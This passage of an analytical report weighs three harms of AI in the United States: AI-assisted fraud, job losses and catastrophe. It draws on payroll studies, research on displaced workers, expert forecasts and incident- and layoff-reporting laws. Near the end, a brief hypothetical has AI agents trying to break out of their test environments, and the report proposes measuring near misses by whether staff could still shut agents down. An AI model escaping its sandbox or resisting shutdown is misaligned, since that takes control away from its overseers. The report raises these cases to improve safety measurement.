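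The timing also supports them. In *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming notes that junior hiring in their data began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. The Australian and other foreign records also count against purely American causes, such as a 2022 tax change that stopped companies from immediately deducting software development costs.

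Other studies agree at least in part. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a New York Fed analysis that linked the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work and found that AI didn't explain it. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026). Fairlie and Wu also found some relationship between remote work and unemployment in 2026.

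Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer this well by pointing out that the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They then repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the ADP records, and exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two teams therefore disagree mainly because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler built their hiring records from online CVs and classified people as junior by their position and work history, while the payroll study used age.

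I would expect a one-time shift to remote work to have most of its effect within a few years, but the gap in the payroll records was still widening in June 2026.

 

Remote work and AI may also reinforce each other. Deming suggests that remote work broke junior office jobs into separate written tasks, which are what AI handles best. If so, the decline can't be neatly divided between the two causes, because AI would have done less damage in offices that had never gone remote.

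### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

A company's announcement that it is cutting 1,000 jobs because of AI is weak evidence that AI now does the work of 1,000 people. The company may be citing AI to make the cuts look better, as Oxford Economics suspected. It may also be cutting staff to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work later. Few people check a year later whether the company has hired replacements.

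Fairlie and Wu quote the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do any of the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies, so he has a reason to play down the damage. But firms do blame AI for layoffs it didn't cause, which makes counts of AI-related layoffs too high. The counts also miss reduced hiring, which accounts for most of the change in the payroll records.

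Unemployment benefit claims are a better source, because they come from people who have lost their jobs and don't depend on the employer's explanation. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses them to follow AI-related job losses in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in jobs exposed to AI.

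That seems to conflict with the ADP records, in which young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave. But departures include resignations, and people resign less when other jobs are hard to find. If resignations fall from 20 to 12 per 1,000 workers and layoffs rise from 5 to 8, total departures still fall, from 25 to 20. So layoffs could have risen modestly even though the payroll figures show fewer departures.

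### Why heavy use of AI can cost few jobs

Denmark has the best data on what happens when people use AI at work. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers came from 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, and compared chatbot users with similar people who didn't use them, before and after chatbots arrived.

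Even where employers did nothing to support chatbot use, about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job. Where employers encouraged their use and provided both tools and training, 93% had used them, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Yet on average chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% in either direction.

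About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other work tasks, and some had new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. A few moved to better-paid occupations, but too few to raise average pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard also found fewer young workers in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbots hadn't cut young people's jobs any more than other workplaces had. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of young workers' job losses, at least up to December 2024, when the records end. It has two weaknesses. A firm that stopped hiring juniors because it expected to use AI soon would look like a firm without AI. And the chatbots of 2024 mostly answered questions, whereas the coding agents of 2026 can carry out long tasks by themselves.

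American adoption figures also depend on whether researchers ask firms or workers. The Census Bureau found that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023, but that figure is now three years old and counts a shop with three employees the same as a large bank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite surveys of American workers in which nearly half use AI. Many employees, like the Danish workers, probably started using it without waiting for their employer.

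Speeding up one task also raises a worker's total output by a smaller percentage. If a programmer spends a third of her week writing code and AI doubles her coding speed, she saves a sixth of the week, and her output rises by at most 20%. The gain is smaller if her code has to wait for a colleague to review it.

There are several such steps between AI speeding up a task and a worker losing a job. The table multiplies the figures for these steps in two hypothetical cases, both in a country with 160 million workers.

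| | Early use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers who are in exposed occupations | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those who use AI | 50% | 90% |
| Working time that AI saves them | 10% | 40% |
| Share of the saved time that employers turn into job cuts | 25% | 50% |
| Fall in total employment | 0.25% | 3.6% |
| Jobs lost | 400,000 | 5.8 million |

A loss of 400,000 jobs spread over several years would be very hard to see in national employment figures, because employment changes for many other reasons. The calculation leaves out the new work that cheaper production can create, so it probably overstates the losses in both cases.

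The payroll results are similarly small relative to the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and a little over half of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall in employment among these exposed young workers equals about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, even if AI caused all of it. The loss may still be serious for the young people affected.

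### Why the losses could speed up

The number of lost jobs grows more than fourteenfold in the second column of the table, though no single factor grows more than fourfold. Better AI could raise several factors at once. More people would use it, it would save each of them more time, and once it could do a whole job, employers would have less reason to give the saved time back to the same workers.

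National figures would also look calm at the start of an S-shaped path of adoption, like the one in Levy Yeyati's model. If AI will eventually displace 20% of workers, and 1% of that displacement has happened so far, then about 0.04% of the workforce is displaced each year if adoption is slow (κ = 0.2) and 0.16% if it is fast (κ = 0.8). Neither rate would be visible in the national figures. But fast adoption would reach its halfway point, when 4% of workers lose their jobs in a year, in less than six years, while slow adoption would take 23 years to reach its own. The calm of the past four years therefore does little to show which path the economy is on.

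Fairlie and Wu suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for its effects on graduates to show. If they are right, most of the studies above cover a period too early to show those effects. Their result for summer 2026 is mildly reassuring, but firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, and one summer gives them little time to reorganise.

Cutting jobs only by hiring less also limits how fast a firm can shrink. If 15% of its staff leave each year and it replaces none of them, it shrinks by at most 15% a year without dismissing anyone. A firm that dismisses people has no such limit. Kaymak's figures show no sign that workers in exposed occupations are losing their jobs faster than before, so American employers as a group don't seem to have started cutting jobs through dismissals.

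## What a lost job costs, and the three harms on a common scale

Some job losses do much more harm than others, so counting them isn't enough to measure the harm. Someone who finds equally good work within a month loses little, while someone who never gets back to her old pay can lose more than $100,000. Economists have followed workers and regions for decades after earlier waves of job losses. With some further assumptions, we can use their estimates to compare the harm from lost jobs with the harm from fraud and catastrophe.

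### Pay after a mass layoff

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) uses official records from Pennsylvania to follow workers' pay from 1974 to 1986. It compares workers who kept their jobs throughout with workers who had been with one employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986, around the time the firm shrank by 30% or more. Most of those who left had probably lost their jobs rather than resigned.

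The workers who left at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, $2,804 less than the comparison group. By 1986 they earned $8,008 less than that group. The increase in the annual gap, about $5,200, is a simple estimate of what losing the job cost them each year. Their pay had fallen by only $2,108, but that figure leaves out the rises they would probably have had if they had stayed.

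For the full sample of 6,435 displaced workers, pay was still about 25% below the expected level five years later, with little sign of further recovery. Time out of work explained at most a quarter of the total loss, and the rest came from lower pay, most of it in new jobs. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that pay fell because some skills are useful only to one employer, some firms pay above the market rate, and some underpay people early in their careers and make up for it later.

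Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, so the losses there may have been unusually large. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) covers the whole country, using Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It studied men aged 50 or under who left a firm during a mass layoff after at least three years there. Their lost pay over 20 years averaged $77,557 in 2000 prices, or 1.7 years' pay. That total discounts later losses by 5% a year, so $100 lost ten years later counts as about $61.

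The loss was $50,953 for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 5%, and $121,982 for those who lost them when it was 8% or more. If AI displaces many people at the same time, each of them may therefore lose more.

These figures don't apply to every layoff. American employers laid off about 9 million people a quarter in 2011, and Davis and von Wachter think that many of these job losses, perhaps most, caused little hardship. Their estimates also depend on the comparison group, and would be about a quarter lower if it included people who had left their employers outside a mass layoff.

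### Deaths after job loss

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania records with deaths up to 2006. In the year after losing a long-held job, men were 50% to 100% more likely to die than similar men who had not lost theirs. Twenty years later, their risk was still 10% to 15% higher. If that difference lasts for life, a man displaced at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

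Firms might lay off their least healthy workers first, which would make job loss look more dangerous than it is. To check, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss cannot affect that comparison. After they allowed for the share of workers who lost their jobs, the effect on mortality was about as large as before. This is good evidence that job loss itself shortened lives.

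The size of the effect may not carry over to other places. Davis and von Wachter describe Pennsylvania in those years as a very bad case, and the study covers only men. Research in Sweden and Norway also found more deaths after job loss, but a Finnish study did not. For older Dutch men with steady jobs, *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* (2015) estimates that the sudden closure of their firm raised the chance of dying within five years by 0.6 percentage points, or six extra deaths for every 1,000 men who lost their jobs.

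### Regions hit by Chinese imports

Job losses can also harm people who keep their jobs, for example when a town's shops lose customers. Studies of individual workers miss most of this. *The China Syndrome* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) therefore compared whole regions of the United States as imports from China grew between 1990 and 2007. Regions that made furniture or toys faced far more competition than those making goods that China hardly exported.

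American imports can also rise because Americans are buying more of everything, so Autor and colleagues used the rise in Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the growth that came from China. Import competition explained about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment over the period. They compared a region more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. From 2000 to 2007, the share of people with a job fell by 0.8 percentage points more in the more exposed region.

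The harm outlasted the growth in imports, which levelled off around 2010. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) estimate in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* that employment rates and incomes in the exposed regions were still lower in 2019 than they would otherwise have been. For every 100 manufacturing jobs lost to import competition, total employment fell by about 86 jobs relative to the population. Few people left these regions, and only immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39 did so in noticeable numbers.

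A region can recover even if its original workers do not. *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) finds that after 2010, new jobs outside manufacturing more than replaced the lost factory jobs in exposed regions. Young adults and immigrants filled most of them. The people who had worked there before the shock mostly stayed, and their earnings did not fully recover. A region's total employment in 2019 does not show those losses.

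### Why AI job losses could cost more or less

AI mostly affects office work, where people who lost their jobs in the past sometimes lost little income. Jacobson and colleagues found that five years after leaving their jobs, workers from finance, insurance and property earned only 3.5% less than expected, compared with 40% less for workers from steel and other primary metals. The finance figure comes from 183 people whose industry was growing quickly, so many could have found similar work nearby. If AI shrinks the whole field, workers who lose their jobs would have to change careers. Manufacturing workers who found another factory job lost 17% to 19% of their pay, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%.

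The damage would also be spread more evenly, because nearly every city has accountants and office clerks, whereas Chinese imports hit some towns very hard and left others almost untouched. A city that loses 2% of its jobs will probably keep its shops and tax revenue, but a town that loses its main factory may not. The regions that suffered most from imports had few graduates and depended on a narrow range of industries, while most office workers live in places with better prospects. But moving would help office workers less if AI were replacing the same jobs everywhere.

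Cheaper goods and services could offset part of the harm, but comparisons between regions cannot measure this benefit. Suppose cheap imports raise real incomes by 3% everywhere, while lost jobs lower them by 2% in one region. The comparison shows a 2% loss in that region, although its people are 1% better off. Autor and colleagues conclude that Chinese imports made the United States as a whole slightly better off, but probably made a substantial number of regions poorer, even after allowing for cheaper goods.

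The gains from AI could be much larger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median economist's forecasts imply an American economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, compared with $43.7 trillion in the general forecast. The extra $11 trillion in that year alone could give $1 million to each of the 10 million people whose jobs those economists expect AI to remove. But when Chinese imports grew, benefits replaced very little of the lost income. In the affected regions, disability payments rose more than thirty times as much from 1990 to 2007 as payments from the programme for workers who had lost jobs to trade.

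The main effect in the American payroll records is that firms hire fewer young people. The studies of displaced workers are least useful here, because a graduate who isn't hired has no long-held job to lose. If she earns $40,000 instead of $50,000 for three years and then catches up, she loses $30,000, but she could lose far more if the bad start holds her back for decades.

### How many lost jobs equal the losses from fraud

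Fraud can be compared with lost jobs by dividing the money that victims lose by the lifetime loss of one displaced worker. At a round $100,000 per worker, the $893 million in the FBI's AI-labelled complaints for 2025 equals the losses of about 8,900 displaced workers. The $20.877 billion from all reported internet crime equals the losses of about 209,000.

Davis and von Wachter's estimates can replace the round figure. They put the average loss at $77,557 in 2000 prices, which is about $145,000 in 2025 prices because American consumer prices rose by roughly 87% between those years.

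| Estimated loss per displaced worker | In 2025 prices | Workers whose losses equal AI-labelled fraud | Workers whose losses equal all reported internet crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, average year | $71,000 | 12,600 | 294,000 |
| Men, unemployment below 5% | $95,000 | 9,400 | 220,000 |
| Men, average year | $145,000 | 6,200 | 144,000 |
| Men, unemployment 8% or more | $228,000 | 3,900 | 92,000 |

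These figures count only lost pay. Sullivan and von Wachter also put a dollar value on the years of life that displaced workers lose. They value a life at $5 million and a loss of 1.5 years at about $100,000, which is half the $200,000 of pay that their average worker lost. Raising the $145,000 by half would lower the number of workers in the third row to about 4,100. The $100,000 may be too low, because it roughly matches spreading $5 million over 75 years. A man of 40 could expect only about 35 more years, and spreading the $5 million over those would more than double the estimate.

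Between 2007 and 2009, about 2.3 million Americans a year lost jobs they had held for at least three years. Adding even 6,200 workers to that figure would raise it by only about 0.3%, which nobody would notice in the national statistics, but it would cost as much as all the AI-labelled fraud of 2025.

The amount lost to AI-assisted fraud is a larger source of uncertainty in this comparison than the cost of a lost job, which changes the number of workers only about threefold, from 3,900 to 12,600. If the true fraud losses were twenty times the reported ones, which is probably too high, the average-year figure would rise from 6,200 to 123,000. If all the AI-labelled cases did involve AI but four-fifths of the losses would have happened anyway, the figure would fall to about 1,200. Better data on fraud would therefore improve the comparison more than another study of displaced workers.

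### Expected deaths from a catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030 were 0.08% with slow progress and 1% with rapid progress. Multiplying these probabilities by 800 million deaths gives about 640,000 and 8 million expected deaths.

Strictly, calculating expected deaths requires a mean probability, but the institute reports only medians. If nine experts gave a 0.08% chance and a tenth gave 10%, the median would be 0.08% and the mean about 1.1%. Using the mean would raise expected deaths from 640,000 to about 8.6 million.

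The calculation also leaves out smaller catastrophes. A 1% chance of an AI-assisted pandemic that kills 10 million people would add 100,000 expected deaths, though it falls far below the survey's threshold. Catastrophes above the threshold would kill at least 800 million people. Both omissions make the totals too low for anyone who accepts the experts' probabilities.

The figures for fraud and jobs cover only the United States, so a fair comparison counts only American deaths. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States. If a catastrophe killed the same share of people in every country, expected American deaths would be about 26,000 with slow progress and 320,000 with rapid progress.

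Economists convert deaths into money by asking what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $50 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, together they would pay $5 million to prevent one expected death. Sullivan and von Wachter's 2009 figure of $5 million is about $7.5 million in 2025 prices.

### The three harms side by side

The three harms have to be compared within the same scenario, because it would be misleading to combine the risk of catastrophe under rapid progress with the job losses expected under slow progress. The table covers the United States from 2026 to 2030.

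| Expected loss, 2026–2030 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-labelled fraud | $7 billion | $10 billion |
| Jobs lost to AI | $58 billion (400,000 workers) | $700 billion (4.8 million workers) |
| AI catastrophe | $190 billion (26,000 expected deaths) | $2,400 billion (320,000 expected deaths) |

The fraud figures are interpolated linearly between the institute's forecasts of cybercrime losses and assume that AI-labelled complaints keep their 4.3% share of the total, though that share will probably rise. The 4.8 million workers are half of the fall in labour force participation that economists expect by 2030 if progress is rapid. The 400,000 comes from the hypothetical "early use" example in the discussion of labour-market data, because the surveys give no such figure for slow progress. Each lost job is counted as $145,000 and each death as $7.5 million.

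Catastrophe ranks first in both columns and fraud ranks last. The catastrophe figure is only a little over three times the figure for jobs in each scenario, so jobs would rank above catastrophe if the median expert overestimated the chance of catastrophe by a factor of four. The two harms are equal when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.024% with slow progress, or about 0.29% with rapid progress.

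We can't tell from the table which of the two harms is larger, because forecasts of such small probabilities are too unreliable. But the table does show that neither harm is negligible compared with the other.

Job losses rank more securely above AI-labelled fraud. In the slow scenario, fraud would be the larger harm only if AI displaced fewer than about 50,000 long-serving workers in five years. Even if all 400,000 lost jobs were first jobs that people missed out on, at a cost of $30,000 each, the total would still be $12 billion.

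Under-reporting of fraud could still change the order. If true fraud losses were twenty times the reported ones, they would reach $146 billion with slow progress, more than twice the figure for jobs and not far below the figure for catastrophe. If AI caused only a fifth of those losses, its share would be $29 billion and fraud would again rank last. With rapid progress, fraud ranks last even at twenty times the reported amount.

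The order also depends on what one counts. The next table stays with the slow scenario.

| Measure, United States, 2026–2030 | AI-labelled fraud | Jobs lost to AI | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens at all | Almost certain | Almost certain | 0.08% |
| Expected loss in money | $7 billion | $58 billion | $190 billion |
| Expected deaths | Unknown | 2,400 | 26,000 |
| Expected number of people affected | 180,000 | 400,000 | 270,000 |

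The estimate of deaths from job losses applies the Dutch figure of six extra deaths per 1,000 to everyone who loses a job, which is probably too high for young workers, who rarely die of any cause. Catastrophe causes more expected deaths than job losses if its chance is above about 0.0075%, or one in 13,000. That threshold is less than a tenth of the median expert's estimate, so catastrophe's rank above job losses is much more secure when harm is measured in deaths than in money. Crime figures record victims' financial losses but not deaths, although sextortion has driven some victims to suicide.

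Job loss ranks first by number of people affected. The figure for catastrophe is 0.08% of about 340 million Americans, which assumes that such an event would affect everyone. The figure for fraud assumes that the average loss stays near $40,000. If there were twenty victims for every complaint, the fraud figure would rise to about 3.7 million people and fraud would rank first. Two people may therefore agree about every probability and disagree about whether scams or catastrophe is the main harm of AI only because one counts victims and the other counts deaths.

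### What money and deaths leave out

When a swindler takes $10,000 from a pensioner, the money still exists. Economists call this a transfer. Strictly speaking, society loses only the resources used to commit or prevent the crime, such as the swindler's time and the bank's security. Few people would count the swindler's gain as a benefit that offsets the pensioner's loss. The table counts the whole sum as harm, which is reasonable for comparing what victims suffer but overstates how much poorer fraud makes the country.

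Part of the loss from a layoff is also a transfer. If a worker was paid more than the market rate, the firm keeps the difference as profit or passes it on to customers in lower prices. But if she had skills that only her old employer could use, their value disappears with the job. Deaths have no offsetting gain, so fraud and layoffs look larger relative to catastrophe when we add up victims' losses than when we measure society's net loss.

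A dollar also matters more to someone who has less money. In Davis and von Wachter's study, women who lost their jobs lost $38,033, about half as much as men, mainly because they had earned less. Measured in years of former pay, the losses were almost the same, at 1.5 years for women and 1.7 for men. A ranking in dollars therefore gives a low-paid worker's loss about half the weight of a better-paid worker's, even if it disrupts her life just as much. Age matters too, because a 30-year-old worker has decades to recover at least some of what he loses, while a retired victim of investment fraud may never earn the money back.

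The $145,000 excludes the wider consequences of job loss, including its effects on other people. Davis and von Wachter review research suggesting that children do worse at school after a parent loses a job, and that sons of fathers with lasting pay losses earn less as adults. Child poverty and deaths related to drugs and alcohol also rose more in the regions most exposed to Chinese imports than elsewhere.

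Some harms, such as fake nude pictures of a schoolgirl or the end of free elections in a country, have no sensible price. Human extinction would count in these tables as about ten times the death of 800 million people. That figure gives no weight to the loss of all later generations. Whether people who would otherwise have been born should count is a moral question that can't be resolved by surveying experts.

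## Observations that would tell the three accounts apart

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and data from the next five years could settle part of it. A new observation helps tell the accounts apart only if it is more likely on one account than on the others. Suppose an analyst gives a one-in-three chance to the view that small malicious actors will do the most harm, and fraud labelled as AI-related then doubles. She had thought this 90% likely if the view is right and 70% likely if it is wrong, so her estimate should rise only to 39%. Suppose instead that a beginner working alone extorts money from a hundred companies, which she had thought 50% likely if the view is right and 10% likely if it is wrong. Her estimate should then rise to 71%.

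### What each account predicts

| Main harm | Prediction | Data that would show it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small malicious actors | Losses from AI-assisted crime grow faster than losses from all crime | AI-labelled share of losses in the FBI's yearly report, with household surveys as a check | The share stays near 4% for years and surveys find no hidden growth |
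| Small malicious actors | People with little skill do as much damage as organised groups used to | Police and court files on offenders' training, accomplices and victims | Large attacks still come from skilled offenders or gangs |
| Small malicious actors | Crime jumps when capable models become free to download | Monthly reports to banks and police around each release | Several releases pass without a jump |
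| Economic dislocation | The gap between exposed and other occupations spreads from young workers to all ages | Payroll records by age and occupation | The gap closes, or stays among people who started work after 2022 |
| Economic dislocation | Displaced workers take longer to find comparable work | Unemployment claims linked to later pay | People from exposed occupations recover as fast as others |
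| Catastrophe | Near misses become more frequent and more severe per unit of AI use | Incident reports divided by the hours that AI agents run | Both fall for years while AI becomes more capable |
| Catastrophe | Everyday losses stay modest | FBI losses and payroll records | Losses from crime or lost jobs exceed the expected loss from catastrophe |

Publicity alone could raise the AI share of the FBI's figures, because complaints are labelled by what victims write. The FBI could correct for this by taking a random sample of 1,000 complaints each year and checking the messages and payment records for signs of AI, using the same rules each year. Researchers using court files would also have to check the offenders' backgrounds. The Seoul case, for example, would not support the prediction about unskilled offenders, because the alleged ringleader had worked for a security company.

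The employment gap can spread to older workers even if AI displaces no experienced workers. Someone who was 25 in late 2022 will be about 34 in 2031. If firms hired fewer people her age, they will have fewer 34-year-olds by then. A gap among people in their forties would be much stronger evidence of displacement, because they started their careers long before ChatGPT.

Researchers should count near misses per hour of agent operation, just as they count self-driving crashes per mile. They should rate severity on a fixed scale, using measures such as how many outside systems the agents reached and whether staff could still shut the agents down.

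Modest everyday losses are just as likely if AI is nearly harmless, so by themselves they are not evidence of a coming catastrophe, but they do affect the ranking of harms. With slow progress, the expected loss from catastrophe came to about $190 billion over five years, so job losses from AI costing $300 billion would rank first unless the estimated chance of catastrophe had also risen.

### Separating cause from coincidence

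Fraud was rising before chatbots existed, so a rise after a model's release is weak evidence that the model caused it. Researchers need to estimate how fraud would have changed without the release. They can do this by tracking fraud over the same period in a similar group that the release did not affect, a method economists call *difference-in-differences*.

Suppose a company releases a free program that clones voices well in Polish but not in Czech.

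| Voice scams reported per month | Before the release | After the release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish speakers | 400 | 600 | +50% |
| Czech speakers | 200 | 240 | +20% |

Without the release, Polish reports would presumably also have risen by 20%, to 480. The other 120 a month are the program's estimated effect, which made scams 1.25 times as common as they would have been. If the researchers had assumed an equal rise in numbers, they would have expected 440 Polish reports and attributed 160 to the program. Percentages make more sense for two populations of different sizes, but the researchers should commit to a method before they see the data.

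With only one month of data on each side of the release, the ratio of 1.25 could also be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.00 to 1.57. With six months on each side at the same rates, the interval narrows to between 1.14 and 1.37. Both intervals assume that scams happen independently, so the true uncertainty is larger if one gang makes hundreds of the calls.

The calculation assumes that scams in the two languages would have grown at the same rate without the release. Researchers can check whether they did in the two years before it. They can also repeat the calculation with a false release date a year earlier, or for burglary, which a voice program shouldn't affect. An apparent effect in either test would mean that something else differs between the two countries. Other events can still distort the result. If Polish banks started warning their customers in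 the month of the release, the estimate would be too low. If gangs moved their callers from Czech victims to Polish ones, it would overstate how much crime the program added.

Most real models work in many languages from the first day, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. Abraham and colleagues therefore looked at deepfake incidents alone, using an algorithm that finds the months in which the level or trend of a series changes abruptly. They first adjusted the series for growing use and for public attention, measured by Google searches. This method can show when the series changed but not why, since a new model, a new law or a new reporting habit can each produce the same jump.

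The United States accidentally created a comparison group in June 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models but let Americans keep using them. Researchers could compare the output of foreign and American programmers who had used those models. They would learn less about crime, because criminals can lie about their nationality or switch to another model.

The natural starting point for measuring AI's effect on jobs is the date a firm adopts it, but firms choose that date. A company already planning to shrink may buy AI to cope with having fewer staff, so job cuts can follow adoption without being caused by it. Firms that adopt AI two years later are a better comparison than firms that never do, because the later adopters also wanted it.

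Suppose early adopters go from 1,000 clerks to 900 over those two years, and later adopters go from 1,000 to 960. The estimated effect is 60 jobs, or 6%. If the later adopters had already stopped hiring because they expected to use AI, the true effect is larger. Competition can also hide part of the effect. If the early adopters won customers from the others and 20 jobs moved with them, then without that shift the early adopters would have had 880 clerks and the others 980, a difference of 100.

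### Missing figures and prevented harm

Without figures on how much AI is used, it can be impossible to tell even whether a harm is rising or falling. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether AI-assisted attacks on large financial companies were causing more data breaches. In records collected by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches in finance and insurance rose from 927 in the year to October 2024 to 1,300 in the following year. Among companies with at least 1,000 employees, they fell from 117 to 50, probably because different organisations contributed records each year. None of the sources separated attacks that used AI from the rest, and nobody knew how many attacks had failed, so Mengesha and colleagues declined to name a trend.

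Researchers sometimes have to use very indirect measures. Abraham and colleagues, for example, estimated deepfake use from the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that eight popular programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every two years. A star doesn't show whether anyone ran the program, let alone used it for fraud.

Mengesha and colleagues calculate how confident an analyst can be in a harm's trend when estimates of both harm and use exist. They call a harm "escalating" if harm per use is rising and use isn't falling, and "mitigating" if use is growing and harm per use isn't. For bad chatbot responses about self-harm, they assumed that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two and the usage figures by a factor of 1.5. They found a 59% chance that the harm was mitigating, a 10% chance that it was escalating and a 32% chance that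 the data couldn't show which. For crashes of self-driving cars, which American companies must report, the chance of "mitigating" was 91%. Mandatory reports of near misses could increase confidence similarly, and they would show escalation if the catastrophe account is right.

Successful precautions create a different problem, because they remove the evidence of the danger. Suppose AI agents try to leave their test environments 1,000 times in one year and succeed in 10% of cases. The next year they try 2,000 times, but better safeguards cut the success rate to 2%, so break-outs fall from 100 to 40. A company that counted only break-outs might conclude that its agents had become safer and relax the safeguards.

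Companies can avoid this mistake by recording blocked attempts too. They can also run every new model through the same closed simulation with the safeguards off, to measure the model separately from its safeguards. Comparing companies helps if they adopt a safeguard at different times, though the most worried company may adopt it first. Forecasts have the same problem. If an alarming forecast persuades a government to act and nothing bad follows, the forecast may still have been correct when it was made.

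Counting the largest events takes too long. Nine years without an AI catastrophe, from late 2022 to late 2031, would rule out only rates above about one every three years. Smaller incidents can help fill the gap if their sizes follow a regular pattern. Suppose 100 AI incidents a year cost more than $1 million each. If 30 of those cost more than $10 million, and each further tenfold increase in cost also leaves 30% of the incidents, there would be about 0.24 a year above $100 billion, or one every four years. If each tenfold increase leaves only 10%, there would be one every thousand years. A few years of good loss records could be enough to distinguish 30% from 10%.

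That calculation extends a pattern across four or five orders of magnitude and assumes that the largest incidents have the same causes as the small ones. The assumption is reasonable for software failures, since the same fault can stop one shop's payments or a whole country's. It fails for an engineered pathogen, because we can't estimate how often somebody will release one by counting scams.

### Reporting schemes for AI incidents

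Better incident counts require companies to report in a common format. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents, which countries can choose whether to adopt. Its 29 criteria cover details such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system. Mengesha and colleagues note that, even with standard definitions, there is still no agreement on how to analyse incidents or compare them over time.

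Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants, to be reported to national authorities. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The duties for those developers already apply. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in the National Law Review, so Article 73 will probably yield little data before then.

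According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to combine or publish the two sets of European reports. The Act's definition of a serious incident also leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. Researchers may therefore have no access to the best European data on near misses.

California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act will follow in 2027. Both require incident reports from only a handful of leading developers, and the reports cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over AI. This makes them a poor source on fraud but well suited to testing the catastrophe account's prediction. Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement to make the reports public. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reports specifically about AI incidents.

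To test the prediction about near misses, a regulator would need to publish only the number of incidents at each level of severity, the number of blocked attempts and the total hours that agents ran each year. Publishing combined totals for all developers would protect most of their commercial secrets.

### Reporting schemes for layoffs

American employers must give advance notice of large layoffs, and New York has asked them since 2025 whether AI or automation is a reason. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that in the following year no employer cited AI in its notice. But Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counted 142,393 announced job cuts nationwide that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026. That was 21% of all cuts and 2.6 times as many as a year earlier. If those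 cuts were spread evenly by population, New York would have had roughly 8,000.

The two counts measure different things, because some announced cuts never happen and others are too small to require a notice. But the difference between Challenger's 8,000 and New York's zero is hard to explain unless some employers give investors one reason and the state another. An employment lawyer quoted by Giella says the problem is a lack of guidance about what counts as AI-related and whether employers have to answer. Both figures are therefore weak evidence of how many jobs AI eliminates.

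California's SB 951, signed on 30 September 2026, requires more detail. If AI or other automation causes a layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must state in the notice how many of the job losses are due to automation, which tasks it will automate and what type of technology it will use. The state must publish a summary every quarter and, by January 2028, report to legislators on AI's effects on hiring. National Law Review's *California Amends Cal/WARN Act to Require AI and Automation Disclosures* (2026) states that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, while Giella gives July 2027.

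Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* points out that the size thresholds for layoff notices have not changed. California requires notice of layoffs that affect at least 50 people at a site with 75 or more employees. A company that replaces 40 clerks with software doesn't have to file a notice, and neither does a company that stops hiring graduates. Connecticut has also required employers to address AI in layoff notices since October 2026.

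A second New York bill, the AI Labor Information Act, would cover hires that employers didn't make. It would apply to businesses with more than 50 employees and to every publicly traded company. By 1 March each year, they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, how many positions they had left unfilled, and any changes in workers' hours. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that both chambers passed the bill in June 2026 and that a business could pay up to $500 for each day it fails to report.

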